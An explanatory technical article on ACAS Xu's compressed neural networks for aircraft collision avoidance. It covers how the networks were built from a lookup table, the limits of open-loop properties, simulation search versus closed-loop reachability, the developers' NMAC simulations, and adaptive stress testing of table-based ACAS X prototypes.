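# Simulation search and closed-loop reachability on the neural network versions of ACAS Xu

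## ACAS Xu, its neural networks and the two ways of checking them

ACAS Xu (Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu) detects other aircraft near an unmanned aircraft and commands a manoeuvre when a collision threatens. It belongs to the ACAS X family, the intended successor to TCAS II, the collision avoidance system that large airliners carry today. The ownship is the aircraft that carries the system, and the intruder is the aircraft the ownship must avoid. Once a second, ACAS Xu takes in the positions and motions of both aircraft and issues a command, known as an advisory.

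The full system can command climbs and descents as well as turns. The neural networks handle only turns, choosing among five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). Even the strong turn is gentle, taking two minutes to complete a full circle.

The event to avoid is a near mid-air collision (NMAC), which need not involve contact. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, gives the usual definition of an NMAC as two aircraft being less than 500 ft apart horizontally and less than 100 ft apart vertically at the same moment. The intruder is then inside a cylinder centered on the ownship, 1,000 ft across and 200 ft tall.

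### The table of scores

Nobody wrote the avoidance rules by hand. The designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which a decision-maker observes a state, picks an action, pays a cost, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. In this model a collision costs a great deal and an alert costs a little, since a system that turned the aircraft away from every distant speck would be useless. Dynamic programming then gives every action in every state a score, by working backwards from the end of the encounter. If low scores are good, the score satisfies

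Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the minimum over the next actions a′. In words: the cost of the action now, plus the average, over everything that might happen next, of the best score available from there. So each score already contains a look ahead. It is a look ahead on average, though, and if a path to a collision is improbable enough under the model, the cheapest advisory may leave that path open.

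The state has seven variables. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) take the ranges of distance, angle and speed below from the networks' training data.

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance between the aircraft | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| θ | bearing of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | −180° to 180° |
| ψ | heading of the intruder relative to the ownship's | −180° to 180° |
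| v_own | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| τ | time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation | 0 to 100 s |
| a_prev | previous advisory | one of five |

Most of these quantities vary continuously, and a table cannot hold a score for every possible value, so the designers used a grid of values. Julian, Lopez and colleagues, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, counted 120 million grid states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which take up more than 2 GB. The raw output of the dynamic programming took up hundreds of gigabytes, and the designers had already reduced it by a factor of 180 by dropping grid points where the scores changed smoothly. When the real state falls between grid points, the system uses the scores for the nearest one.

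Two gigabytes fits easily on a phone, but aircraft computers have less memory, and certification makes changing their hardware slow and expensive. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) estimates that a representation would have to be smaller than 120 MB to run on older avionics. The latest variants of GE Aerospace's flight management computer still have only 512 MB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

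### Forty-five networks

The solution was to store a function that approximates the table. The first attempt, a single neural network with seven inputs and five outputs, cut the storage a thousandfold. But Julian and colleagues found that computing an advisory with it took 50 times as long as looking one up in the table, and the system may have to handle 30 intruders within one second. They therefore split the table by two of its variables, the previous advisory, which has five values, and τ, which has nine on the grid. They trained a small network on each of the 45 resulting sub-tables, and only one of these networks has to run for any given state.

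Each network takes the five remaining variables (distance, bearing, relative heading and the two speeds) and outputs five scores, one per advisory, with six layers of 50 neurons in between. A neuron multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. Each network has 13,305 weights and constants, so all 45 networks have just under 600,000, which take up 2.4 MB at four bytes each. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) puts the total at less than 3 MB. The 2018 paper gives 45 neurons per layer, but the networks in general circulation have 50. The sign convention also differs, so the best score is the highest in the 2018 paper and the lowest in the circulating networks.

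The previous advisory and τ determine which network runs. N(i, j) is the network for the i-th previous advisory, in the order clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right, and the j-th value of τ. If the last advisory was weak left and the aircraft will lose vertical separation in 5 seconds, N(2, 3) runs. Its output becomes the previous advisory for the next step, and so helps select the next network. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list the τ values as 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds, while Bak and Tran list 50 instead of 40. This discrepancy doesn't matter for two aircraft that stay at the same altitude, because τ is then always zero and only the five networks N(1, 1) to N(5, 1) run.

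This switching gives the controller a one-step memory, so two encounters with identical geometry can produce different advisories if the previous advisories differed. Katz and colleagues observed that the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory.

### Systems that share the name

Researchers use the name ACAS Xu, or similar names, for several systems, and a result about one does not automatically hold for another.

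| System | What produces the advisory | Distinguishing features |
|---|---|---|
| Early ACAS Xu table | lookup table of 120 million states | source of the networks' training data |
| Compressed networks | 45 networks with five inputs each | both speeds can vary |
| HorizontalCAS | 40 networks with three inputs each | open source; both speeds fixed at 200 ft/s |
| ACAS sXu networks | smaller networks with different state variables | for small drones |
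| Standardised ACAS Xu | lookup tables | covers turns, climbs and descents |

HorizontalCAS is the easiest to confuse with the 45 networks, because it has the same five advisories and its designers modelled it on early prototypes of ACAS Xu. Christensen and colleagues report that, with both speeds fixed, each of its networks has to reproduce 53,792 grid points. The system therefore covers about 2.2 million states, compared with 120 million in the early ACAS Xu table. ACAS sXu is a separate member of the family, meant to keep small drones clear of manned aircraft and of each other. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues note that the networks other researchers verified for it were smaller than the 45 and had a different state space.

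The 45 networks imitate an early prototype, and the later standard does not use them. EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), which the American body RTCA issued as DO-386 in the same month, specifies one module for climbs and descents and another for turns. Its statement of scope refers to the optimisation of "the lookup tables". According to EUROCAE, the standardised system goes beyond last-second avoidance and guides the remote pilot in staying well clear of other traffic before a collision hazard develops.

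*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the 45 networks, state by state, with the certified tables, which it describes as the logic in operational use. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99% of states where the table gave clear of conflict, but in only 57 to 70% of states where it gave a turn. Boniol and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of approximating narrow, intricate regions of the table, but that may be only part of the explanation. Their tables have ten values of τ and nearly 90 million states for each previous advisory, about 450 million in all, whereas the networks were trained on 120 million states with nine values of τ. These cannot be the same table, so the disagreement probably reflects both imperfect approximation and changes to the table. Neither a collision nor a proof of safety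 obtained with the networks can therefore be treated as a finding about the standardised system.

### One second by hand

Suppose the ownship is flying at 800 ft/s and the intruder is 10,000 ft dead ahead at the same altitude, flying straight at it at 700 ft/s. The inputs are then ρ = 10,000, θ = 0, ψ = 180°, v_own = 800 and v_int = 700. With τ = 0 and clear of conflict as the previous advisory, N(1, 1) runs. Suppose its scores, invented for this example, are 0.9 for clear of conflict, 0.4 for weak left, 0.5 for weak right, 0.1 for strong left and 0.2 for strong right. Strong left has the lowest score.

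For the next second the ownship turns left at 3 degrees per second. The usual model, the Dubins aircraft, assumes a constant speed v and a constant turn rate u, so after t seconds the ownship has moved (v/u)·sin(ut) forward and (v/u)·(1 − cos(ut)) to the side, with u in radians per second. Here it moves 799.6 ft forward and 20.9 ft to the left, while the intruder flies 700 ft towards it. The new distance is 8,500 ft, the intruder lies 3.1° to the right of the ownship's nose, and the relative heading is 177°. The previous advisory is now strong left, so N(4, 1) computes the next one.

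The rule "turn if the intruder is dead ahead" is an open-loop property, meaning that it concerns a single output of a network for a given set of inputs. Suppose that N(4, 1) outputs strong right, the next network outputs strong left, and the advisories keep alternating. The controller obeys the rule because it advises a turn every second, but the turns cancel and the ownship weaves along an almost straight line. After about 6.7 seconds the two aircraft pass about 135 ft apart, which is an NMAC. If strong left had continued, they would have passed more than 900 ft apart. The alternation is hypothetical, but the rule does not exclude it. Whether the aircraft collide depends on the whole sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them, that is, on the closed loop of controller and motion.

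Katz and colleagues formalize the rule as property φ3, which requires that clear of conflict never has the lowest score when the intruder is ahead and approaching, at a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 ft. The documentation for CAISAR, a verification platform, uses φ3 as a worked example and lists the remaining bounds: a bearing within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, and speeds of at least 980 ft/s for the ownship and 960 ft/s for the intruder. At those speeds the gap closes at more than 1,900 ft/s, so the aircraft meet in less than a second. In that time a strong turn shifts the ownship sideways by less than 25 ft. If the two aircraft are at the same altitude, every state that φ3 covers therefore leads to an NMAC whatever the network outputs. Katz and colleagues proved that φ3 holds for 42 of the networks, but a useful proof of safety would have to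 show that the system never lets the aircraft get into such a state, which φ3 does not address.

A network can also violate an open-loop property without any danger. Property φ2 concerns a distant and much slower intruder, and requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advisory. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 networks but judged them an acceptable by-product of the networks' preference for repeating the last advisory.

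Open-loop properties are still useful. They can expose real flaws, as when a violation of property φ8 revealed an input on which one network was inconsistent with the table. They are also a good test for verification software, which is now their main use. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes 186 such problems, with four properties checked on all 45 networks, six checked on one network each, and a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Solving all 186 would not settle whether aircraft using the networks could collide.

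### Counterexample, certificate and "not proved safe"

The closed-loop question is whether any run from a given set of starting states ends in an NMAC. The set might be every encounter in which the intruder appears at a given distance within some range of bearings and speeds. It contains infinitely many states, so it is impossible to try each one.

Simulation search tests some of the possible starting states. The analyst picks one, repeats the one-second step until the aircraft have passed each other, and checks the distance along the way. A run that ends in an NMAC is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the claim. A clean run shows only that its own starting state was safe. A million clean runs prove nothing about the states in between, and even a very large sample can miss a thin dangerous region. Julian and colleagues, who developed the networks and had simulated millions of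 encounters, wrote that simulations cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state. If the starting states are drawn at random from a stated distribution, a million clean runs do support the statistical conclusion that the chance of an NMAC under that distribution is probably below about three in a million, but they do not prove that any region is safe. Guided methods such as adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to steer a simulator towards its most likely failures, improve the odds of finding a counterexample, but failing to find one still does not prove safety.

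Reachability analysis works on a whole set of states at once. Forward reachability computes a set that contains every state the system can be in after one second, then after two, and so on. Different advisories may have the lowest score in different parts of the set, and the analysis has to follow each of them into the next second, where each selects a different network. The exact shape of the reachable set soon becomes unmanageable, so the software usually encloses it in a simpler, larger shape, called an over-approximation.

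If none of these enlarged sets touches the NMAC cylinder, then no real trajectory does either, and the analyst can certify every starting state in the region, including those that nobody simulated. If one of them does touch the cylinder, the result is ambiguous. For example, if no real trajectory comes closer than 520 ft but the enclosing shape reaches in to 480 ft, the system is safe from that region, but the analysis cannot certify it. The analyst should therefore report the region as "not proved safe" rather than unsafe. The analyst then usually cuts the region into smaller pieces and tries again, because smaller sets need less padding. Another option is to run simulations from inside the uncertified pieces, where a simulated NMAC would show that the region is unsafe.

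Analysts can also run the computation in reverse, from an NMAC back to the states that could have led to it. Bak and Tran do this after rounding the aircraft state to a grid. They refine the grid until the method either proves the rounded system safe or finds a counterexample that also works without rounding.

These results all hold for a simplified model of flight. Bak and Tran assume that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, that the ownship also keeps its speed constant, that the sensors are perfect, and that the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately. An NMAC under such favourable conditions is strong evidence against the networks, because real intruders often do fly straight and a real system must also handle the difficulties the model leaves out. The same assumptions make a certificate weaker than it looks, because it doesn't cover an intruder that turns.

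Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had the networks issue an advisory every two seconds, while Bak and Tran had them issue one every second, so the two teams analysed slightly different closed loops built from the same networks. A certificate from one team would contradict a counterexample from the other only if both analyses used the same starting states, motion model and timing.

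## The developers' simulations of the compressed networks

Julian and colleagues, at Stanford University and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, built the networks and were the first to test them in closed loop. They ran the lookup table and the neural networks through the same simulated encounters and compared how often each system had an NMAC. They concluded that the networks did better than the table, by 18% for the first network they built and by little more than 1% for the 45 networks.

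### Training the networks to keep the advisory

Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce the difference between its outputs and the scores in the table. The usual measure of that difference is the mean squared error, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. But in many states the best two advisories have nearly equal scores, so a small error can make the network rank the wrong one first. A network that Julian and colleagues trained with this measure reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72 to 74% of the time.

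They could have trained the network to pick the best advisory and ignored the scores, but ACAS Xu needs the scores. Because its sensors are imperfect, the system works with several possible states at once, each with a weight b, and picks the advisory a with the best weighted average score:

a* = argmax Σ b(sᵢ) · Q(sᵢ, a)

Their solution was an asymmetric loss, which penalises an error more heavily if it could change the chosen advisory. In the 2018 paper a high score is good, so the dangerous errors are to score the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high. If e is the network's score minus the table's, and c is some factor greater than 1, the penalties are:

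| | Score too low | Score too high |
|---|---|---|
| Best advisory | 4c · e² | e² |
| Each other advisory | e² | c · e² |

The extra factor of four makes up for there being four other advisories for every best one.

Suppose the table scores weak left at 10 and strong left at 8. A network that outputs 8.5 and 9.5 reverses their order, while one that outputs 11.5 and 6.5 preserves it. All four outputs are off by 1.5, so both networks have the same mean squared error. Under the asymmetric loss, the first network's penalty is 11.25c and the second's is only 4.5.

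After four days of training with this loss on four graphics processors, the network matched 90 to 94% of the table's turn advisories. Its best advisory differed from the table's in about 2% of all 120 million states. Its second-best advisory was less accurate, and Julian and colleagues reported in 2016 that the top two advisories, or their order, had changed in 24% of states. This matters because the second-best advisory in one state can still have the best weighted average over several states.

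### The simulated traffic

The simulated flight paths came from an encounter model, a statistical model of how aircraft behave when they are close to each other. *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes how Lincoln Laboratory built such models from about a year of data from 130 American radars. Recorded mid-air collisions are too rare for analysts to rely on, so the models generate new encounters that resemble the recorded traffic.

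Each encounter begins with randomly drawn speeds, altitudes and positions for the aircraft. A dynamic Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables, then gives the probability of each turn rate, climb rate and acceleration at the next time step, given the current ones. Repeated draws produce a complete flight path, in which an aircraft may turn or change its climb rate several times. The intruder is therefore much less predictable than in most reachability studies, where it flies straight.

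Julian and colleagues also added sensor noise, though neither of their papers gives its size. In the 2016 study each encounter had a weight for how likely it was to occur, so the NMAC probability is in effect a weighted share:

P(NMAC) ≈ (total weight of encounters ending in an NMAC) / (total weight of all encounters)

The weighting makes the result depend heavily on what ordinary traffic looks like. Kochenderfer and colleagues sampled a million encounters between aircraft flying under visual flight rules, and most of these aircraft flew straight and level at less than 200 knots, or about 340 ft/s. The networks have to handle speeds of up to 1,200 ft/s. Julian and colleagues do not say which variant of the encounter model they used, but if their traffic was similar, a flaw that appears only at extreme speeds would barely affect the average.

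### One large network, then forty-five small ones

The 1.5 million simulated encounters that later papers usually cite tested the single large network with seven inputs, not the 45 networks that replaced it. Bak and Tran, for example, give that number along with an NMAC probability of about 1 in 10,000. The large network had fewer NMACs, alerts and reversals (changes of turn direction during an encounter) than the table.

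Julian and colleagues then changed the table because it too often produced split alerts, in which the system signals that the conflict is over and then has to command another turn. They trained the 45 networks on the updated table, which took about two hours per network, and tested them in 10 million encounters. The first version of the networks performed clearly worse than the table, and they traced the problem to two features of the training.

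Some of the networks' errors came from a rule in the table against ending an alert too early. The rule penalizes clear of conflict if the previous advisory was a turn and straight flight would bring the aircraft within 4,000 ft of each other. The penalty begins abruptly at 4,000 ft, but a network computes a continuous function, so it blurs the jump and makes errors around it. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and applied it to the networks' output instead. The closest distance in straight flight is simple to calculate. If p is the intruder's position relative to the ownship and w is its relative velocity, the aircraft will be closest after t = −(p · w)/|w|² seconds, at a distance of |p + tw|.

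The other problem was a side effect of the asymmetric loss. In flight, the system adjusts the scores with "online costs", one of which discourages it from weakening a strong turn too soon. In the example above, an online cost of 3 on weak left would lower its score in the table from 10 to 7, below strong left's 8. But the network that had learned scores of 11.5 and 6.5 would still choose weak left, by 8.5 to 6.5. The loss had widened the gap between the best advisory and the next, so the online costs could no longer close it. Julian and colleagues fixed this by applying the online costs before deciding which advisory the loss should treat as the best.

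| System | Encounters | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Alerts | Reversals | Split alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 1.5 million | 1.546 | 55.5% | 0.74% | not reported |
| Single large network | 1.5 million | 1.272 | 53.1% | 0.69% | not reported |
| Updated table | 10 million | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.70% | 9.69% |
| 45 networks, first version | 10 million | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.75% | 7.01% |
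| 45 networks, penalty applied afterwards | 10 million | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.35% | 7.54% |
| 45 networks, also trained with online costs | 10 million | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.14% | 8.01% |

The final version beat the updated table on everything except reversals, which were 16% more frequent. If all 10 million encounters had equal weight, the table would have had 1,472 NMACs and the final networks 1,451. Two independent samples of this size would differ by at least 21 about 70% of the time through chance alone. Using the same encounters for both makes the comparison more precise, but the difference could still easily be luck unless the table and the networks failed in almost exactly the same encounters. The first version's excess of 374 NMACs is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. The simulations therefore show convincingly that a careless compression made the system less safe and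 that better training repaired most or all of the damage, but they don't show that the final 45 networks were safer than the table.

Julian and colleagues attribute the networks' advantage to smoothness. With nearest-point lookup, the table's advisories change in jumps, while a network can respond to the exact state. In one of their example encounters, the network alerts seven seconds before the table does, and the ownship avoids an NMAC. The explanation is plausible for that encounter, but the first version of the 45 networks was just as continuous and had 25% more NMACs than the table. Using nearest-point lookup as the baseline may also have favoured the networks. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe ACAS X as interpolating between neighbouring grid points, which is smoother than taking the nearest one. The networks might have had less of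 an advantage, or none, over a table with interpolation.

Julian and colleagues simulated a different system from the one Bak and Tran analyse. In the simulations, the software adjusted the networks' scores before choosing an advisory. In Bak and Tran's closed loop, the networks' best-scoring advisory goes straight to the aircraft, with no added penalty or online costs. The circulating networks also have larger layers than those in the 2018 paper, so they may not be any of the versions in the table above. A counterexample found in the circulating networks therefore doesn't contradict the developers' figures, and those figures are only indirect evidence about them.

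### What the NMAC probability measures

The result of 1.45 NMACs per 10,000 encounters is an average over simulated traffic, not a rate per flight. The encounter model covers only situations in which air traffic control and the other earlier safeguards have already failed to keep the aircraft apart. Julian and colleagues warned in 2016 that their encounters concentrated on near misses, and that a broader set might not show the same reduction in alerts. A 2025 review by Katz and colleagues cites an estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs is an actual collision.

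An average of this kind is a reasonable thing to measure, because no controller could bring the number of NMACs to zero. Bak and Tran point out that an intruder that is faster than the ownship and manoeuvres to hit it can defeat any system. The useful comparison is with some baseline, and the internationally accepted one is the same traffic without a collision avoidance system:

risk ratio = P(NMAC with the system) / P(NMAC without it)

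Earlier simulations estimated that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when only one of the two aircraft carries it. Julian and colleagues used the table as their baseline and did not report how many NMACs the same encounters would produce with no system. Their results therefore show how much the compression changed safety, but not how much protection the table itself gave.

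A system can have a good risk ratio and still cause some NMACs itself. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million encounters would end in an NMAC without any system. System A prevents 900 of these but causes 50 others by turning the ownship into the path of an intruder it would have passed safely. System B prevents 850 and causes none. Both systems end up with 150 NMACs and a risk ratio of 0.15, but system A caused a third of its NMACs.

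Analysts can distinguish the NMACs that a system failed to resolve from those it induced by comparing each encounter with how it would have unfolded without the system. Drumm (1996) did this to evaluate versions of TCAS at Lincoln Laboratory. Julian and colleagues published only totals, which also limits their comparison of the networks with the table. The first version of the 45 networks had more NMACs than the table in the same set of encounters, so it must have failed in some that the table handled safely, but the published results do not identify those encounters.

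An induced NMAC is not always the controller's fault. Suppose the network orders a left turn that would leave plenty of room, and five seconds later the intruder turns into the ownship's new path. Without the system there would have been no NMAC, yet the advisory may have been the best one available at the time. Sensor noise can have a similar effect by making the intruder appear to be on the wrong side. The developers' simulations included both noise and manoeuvring intruders, so their totals do not separate NMACs caused by these factors from those the networks would have produced with perfect sensors and an intruder flying straight. Bak and Tran raised this objection. They later ran batches of 1.5 million encounters without noise, with starting states drawn uniformly, and separately found an encounter in which the system turned the ownship into a collision it would otherwise have avoided.

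## Adaptive stress testing of ACAS X prototypes

Almost all randomly sampled encounters end safely. At the rate Julian and colleagues measured for the final 45 networks, a simulator would run nearly 7,000 encounters for each NMAC. Adaptive stress testing (AST) steers the simulator towards failures. It uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The algorithm controls the chance events in an encounter, such as the pilots' turns and climbs, and searches for the most probable sequence of them that ends in an NMAC.

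*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) applied AST to a prototype of ACAS X, and later studies used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS and to test a version for small drones. These prototypes are all table-based. No published study appears to have run AST on the 45 compressed networks, so the NMACs described below are failures of other systems.

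### A reward for likely failures

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, divide the simulator into the system under test and its environment. At each step the environment receives a disturbance x, which can be anything random: a gust of wind, a sensor error, a pilot's decision to turn. A disturbance model gives the probability p(x | s) of each disturbance in state s. AST looks for the disturbances that

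maximize p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(x_T−1 | s_T−1), given that the final state s_T is an NMAC.

The probabilities matter because some failure is nearly always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve across the road too late for any driver to avoid it. A search for any collision, however unlikely, would keep returning cases like this.

Lee and colleagues treat the search as a Markov decision process, the kind of model that produced the ACAS Xu table, but with the roles reversed. The decision-maker is now an adversary, its actions are the disturbances, and the collision avoidance system is part of the world it acts on. The adversary's reward has three parts:

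- log p(x | s) for each disturbance along the way
- a constant R, zero or more, if the run ends in an NMAC
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the first part is higher for more likely runs. Suppose a run has three steps, and in each step the intruder either flies straight, with probability 0.9, or turns towards the ownship, with probability 0.1. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.105 and −2.303. With R set to zero and distances invented for the example, four possible runs score as follows.

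| Intruder's three steps | Sum of logarithms | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight, straight, straight | −0.3 | misses by 3,000 ft | −3,000.3 |
| turn, straight, straight | −2.5 | misses by 1,200 ft | −1,202.5 |
| turn, turn, turn | −6.9 | NMAC | −6.9 |
| turn, turn, straight | −4.7 | NMAC | −4.7 |

Neither of the first two runs is an NMAC, but the second scores better, so the search can favor turning the intruder. Without the distance term, it would have no such guidance until it found an NMAC by chance. The scores of the two NMACs differ only in their logarithms, and the last run scores better than the third because it is nine times as probable (0.009 against 0.001).

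This ordering holds only if the penalty for avoiding an NMAC exceeds any likely difference in the logarithms. It usually does when distances are in feet. One NMAC that Lee and colleagues report has a probability density of 5.3 · 10⁻¹⁸, whose logarithm is about −40, while a run that barely avoids an NMAC receives a distance penalty of at least 100.

The distance is an imperfect guide because the NMAC cylinder is much wider than it is tall. An aircraft that passes 300 ft directly above the intruder is 200 ft from an NMAC, but it scores better than one that passes 510 ft to the side at the intruder's altitude, which is only 10 ft from an NMAC.

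### Steering with random seeds

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supplied the ACAS X prototype as a compiled program that did not expose its internal state, so the search could not read, save, or restore that state.

Lee and colleagues got around this by controlling the simulator's random numbers, which are generated from a starting value called a seed. The same seed always produces the same numbers. At each one-second step, the search picks a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model. The simulator then outputs the disturbance's probability, whether an NMAC has occurred, and the miss distance. To go back to an earlier moment, the search restarts the encounter and reuses the seeds that led up to it.

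The algorithm that picks the seeds is Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree in which each branch is a seed and each node is the list of seeds that leads there. A simulation starts at the root and follows the branch with the highest value of

Q(s, x) + c · √(log N(s) / N(s, x))

where Q is the average reward that followed from choosing seed x at node s, N(s) is the number of visits to the node, and N(s, x) is the number of times the search has tried that seed. The second term is a bonus for seeds it has neglected. With c = 100, the value in the experiments, a seed tried 4 times in 100 visits gets a bonus of 107, and one tried 25 times gets 43. The search therefore prefers the neglected seed unless its average reward is more than 64 points lower, which is roughly 64 ft of miss distance.

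When a simulation goes beyond the existing tree, the search adds a node, completes the encounter with random seeds and updates the averages. It also stores the best complete run found so far.

There are so many seeds that the search could try a new one every time and never learn more about the old ones. Lee and colleagues therefore let it add a seed to a node only while the node has fewer than 0.5 · N(s)^0.85 seeds. After 2,000 simulations, this allows about 320 seeds for the first second of the encounter. That is about six simulations per seed on average, although the formula above concentrates the simulations on the promising seeds.

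A drawback of seeds is that neighbouring ones produce unrelated manoeuvres. Seed 17 may produce a hard left turn and seed 18 a gentle climb, so the search cannot tighten a promising turn slightly and can only keep the good draws and make new ones.

### NMACs with two and three aircraft

The tested system was a development version of ACAS Xa, the ACAS X variant that replaces TCAS on large airliners. It commands only climbs and descents, whereas the compressed networks command only turns. Both aircraft carried it, and the two systems exchanged messages to avoid sending both aircraft in the same vertical direction.

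Lincoln Laboratory's encounter model supplied the starting state, which stayed fixed throughout the search. The sensors had no noise. The pilots followed every advisory exactly, five seconds after the first one and three seconds after any later change. The only random element was the pilots' own maneuvering. While they were responding to an advisory, their turns and airspeed changes were still random, but their climbs and descents were not.

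Lee and colleagues searched for NMACs from 100 starting states, running 2,000 simulations of up to 50 seconds from each, and found an NMAC from 18 of the states. For the other 82, they could not tell whether no NMAC was possible or the search had missed one.

Timing was a common cause of NMACs. In one encounter, the system issued a climb advisory to the first aircraft, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before its pilot responded. The first aircraft then started its climb from below the other, which brought them back together. The system reversed its advisory, but too late given the pilot's delay, and the NMAC occurred 36 seconds into the encounter.

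In other NMACs, a pilot manoeuvred hard against the advisory during the five seconds before complying. The system handled most such cases and failed only when the manoeuvre was very aggressive. A third group involved high turn or descent rates, which leave less time and make the intruder's motion harder to estimate. In other encounters, two aircraft were about to pass safely in level flight at different altitudes when one suddenly accelerated towards the other.

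Lee and colleagues thought these sudden manoeuvres were even rarer in reality than in their model. ACAS X gives pilots a traffic alert before it issues any advisory, and a pilot who knows about the other aircraft is less likely to accidentally manoeuvre towards it. The simulator did not include this effect. A designer could make the system intervene earlier as a precaution, but it would then issue more alerts in ordinary traffic. Most of the NMACs had several causes, so it would be hard to fix them one at a time.

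Lee and colleagues compared AST with plain Monte Carlo simulation by giving both methods the same 100 starting states and the same computing time, up to about 2,500 seconds per search on a laptop. Tree search found more NMACs as the computing time increased, while plain simulation found none. This agrees with the 2015 study, in which tree search was better at finding both NMACs and likely NMACs.

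The comparison overstates AST's advantage because it tied plain simulation to a fixed start. An analyst who only wants examples of NMACs can draw a new start for every run. In a separate set of nearly 6 million simulated encounters, which Lee and colleagues cite from FAA documents, a later version of ACAS Xa had an NMAC probability of 1.744 · 10⁻⁴. If every encounter had equal weight, that would be one NMAC in about 5,700 runs, whereas the AST experiment used 200,000 runs to find NMACs from 18 starts. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the two simulations may well have differed in their sensor and pilot models. AST is clearly better at finding a likely failure from a given start, but its advantage in the number of failures found is less clear.

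Lee and colleagues spaced three aircraft equally around a circle, all heading for the center and due to meet there after about 40 seconds. They ran 1,000 simulations from each of 100 starting configurations and found NMACs from 25 of them. In some of these encounters, an aircraft had no good escape because one aircraft was below it and another was descending from above.

The most important finding was a coordination failure among three aircraft. ACAS X decides which aircraft climbs and which descends for one pair at a time. An aircraft that receives contradictory messages from the other two normally stays level while they go around it. In the NMACs that AST found, all three aircraft received contradictory messages and the system gave them the same climb rate, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation.

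One such run had a probability density of 5.8 · 10⁻⁷, compared with 1.0 · 10⁻¹⁶ for the aircraft caught between two others. These densities are useful only for ranking runs, and the ranking is rough when runs differ in length because each extra second adds another factor. But a difference of nine orders of magnitude between runs of 38 and 39 seconds is unlikely to come from length alone. AST found the coordination problem, a real design flaw, without being directed to it, but the ACAS X developers already knew about it and were working on it.

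### Encounters where ACAS X fails and TCAS succeeds

Across three large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS Xa had an NMAC probability 17 to 54% lower than that of TCAS, according to FAA figures. ACAS Xa could still fail in encounters that TCAS handles, and these aggregate figures would not show which ones.

In 2018, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, looked for the encounters that got worse. Their method runs two copies of the simulator side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and feeds both the same seeds. The pilots in the two copies fly identically until the systems behave differently, after which the same seed can produce different manoeuvres. The total reward is

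(R or −d₁) − (R or −d₂) + the sum of all the logarithms from both simulators

where d₁ is the miss distance with ACAS X and d₂ the miss distance with TCAS. In each bracket, R applies if that simulator ends in an NMAC. The highest rewards go to runs in which ACAS X has an NMAC and TCAS does not.

This reward does not always select the most likely of these runs. In ordinary AST, once a run ends in an NMAC, only a higher probability can improve its score. In the differential version, a larger miss distance with TCAS also improves it. If TCAS keeps the aircraft 3,000 ft apart in one run and 800 ft apart in another, the first gains 2,200 points over the second, probably far more than the difference in their log-probabilities. The search may therefore choose an improbable encounter that TCAS resolved easily over a fairly probable one that it resolved narrowly.

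The developers also influenced what the search could find. They already knew that ACAS X could fail when a pilot accelerated hard against an advisory, so Lee and colleagues heavily penalized such runs.

Each search took three hours on one processor, twice as long as ordinary AST, so searching from all 2,700 starting states took 8,100 processor-hours. Lee and colleagues kept the ten best runs from each start, 27,000 in all, and 28 of these runs contained NMACs. The 2020 article also reports a repeat of the experiment with the systems swapped, to find encounters where TCAS failed and ACAS X succeeded.

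| Search | System that has to fail | Starts | Simulations per start | Starts with an NMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft | ACAS Xa 0.8.5 | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
| Three aircraft | ACAS Xa 0.8.5 | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |
| Differential | ACAS Xa 0.10.3, with TCAS succeeding | 2,700 | 3,000 | 10 |
| Differential, swapped | TCAS II 7.1, with ACAS Xa succeeding | 2,700 | 3,000 | 22 |

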